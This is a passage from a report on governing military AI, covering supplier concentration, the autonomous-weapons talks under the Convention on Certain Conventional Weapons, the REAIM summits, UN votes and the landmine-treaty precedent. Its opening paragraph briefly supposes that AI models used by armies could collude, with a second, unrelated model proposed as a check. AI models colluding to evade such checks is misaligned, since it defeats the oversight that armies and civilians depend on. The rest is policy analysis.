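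Some of the remedies conflict. A small number of suppliers is easier to regulate, and most of the results in *Racing to the Precipice* also favour fewer teams, but relying on a few suppliers exposes more armies to the same fault. Buying models from many suppliers reduces that exposure but makes it harder for any one company to enforce a limit. An army could avoid part of this problem by using a second, unrelated model only to check targets, which would also make it harder for the models to collude.

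This literature usually gives defence less attention than it deserves. Hospitals and small water utilities can disconnect equipment from the internet or monitor it independently, as the French blood service did, but they cannot change a foreign hacking unit's incentives.

### Whom the current rules bind

The law of war binds states and armed groups whether or not they use AI. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians and requires precautions before an attack. Rules written for military AI are much weaker. Article 36's duty to review new weapons applies only to parties to the First Additional Protocol, which the United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified.

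The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations on rules at a conference in Geneva in November.

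They did not succeed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

A treaty is still possible, because a group of government experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that directly target people,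 and to restrict the rest.

Even a strong treaty of this kind would leave out much of the AI that armies use now, including decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover a wider range of systems. The latest, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, which says that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it (REAIM, 2026). It also recommends legal reviews, testing, training, audit trails, and procedures for reporting incidents.

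Several of its proposals could ease a security dilemma. It encourages states to share their policies and review methods, visit each other's facilities and consider crisis-communication arrangements. Most of the information shared would concern precautions rather than capability, so it would be safer to share if Armstrong and colleagues are right. But the measures are all voluntary, states need share only what they think is consistent with national security, and the document provides no way for one army to check another's claims.

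Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at the time, and the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at each of the two earlier summits, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's sources mentioned some countries' discomfort with more concrete policies and tension between Washington and its European allies. A later list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, has 45 countries, including Ukraine but not Russia, Israel, Iran, the United States or China.

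Votes at the United Nations show a similar split between the majority and the strongest military powers. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee approved a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The resolution warns of an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). These are the main risks in the ecosystem model. On the same day the committee approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

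Support was lower when the Assembly voted on a demand for human control over AI in nuclear command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations summary. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea). Several of them have separately promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes probably reflect reluctance to accept a common rule more than any wish to leave the decision to software.

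Companies, criminals and activists are not parties to these agreements. A treaty could restrict them only through governments that pass laws, control exports or prosecute people, and some of those governments sponsor hackers.

Countries that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the consensus rule, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty greatly reduced the use of landmines, but Russia, the United States and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. If Russia stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, its neighbours would face the same pressure to leave.
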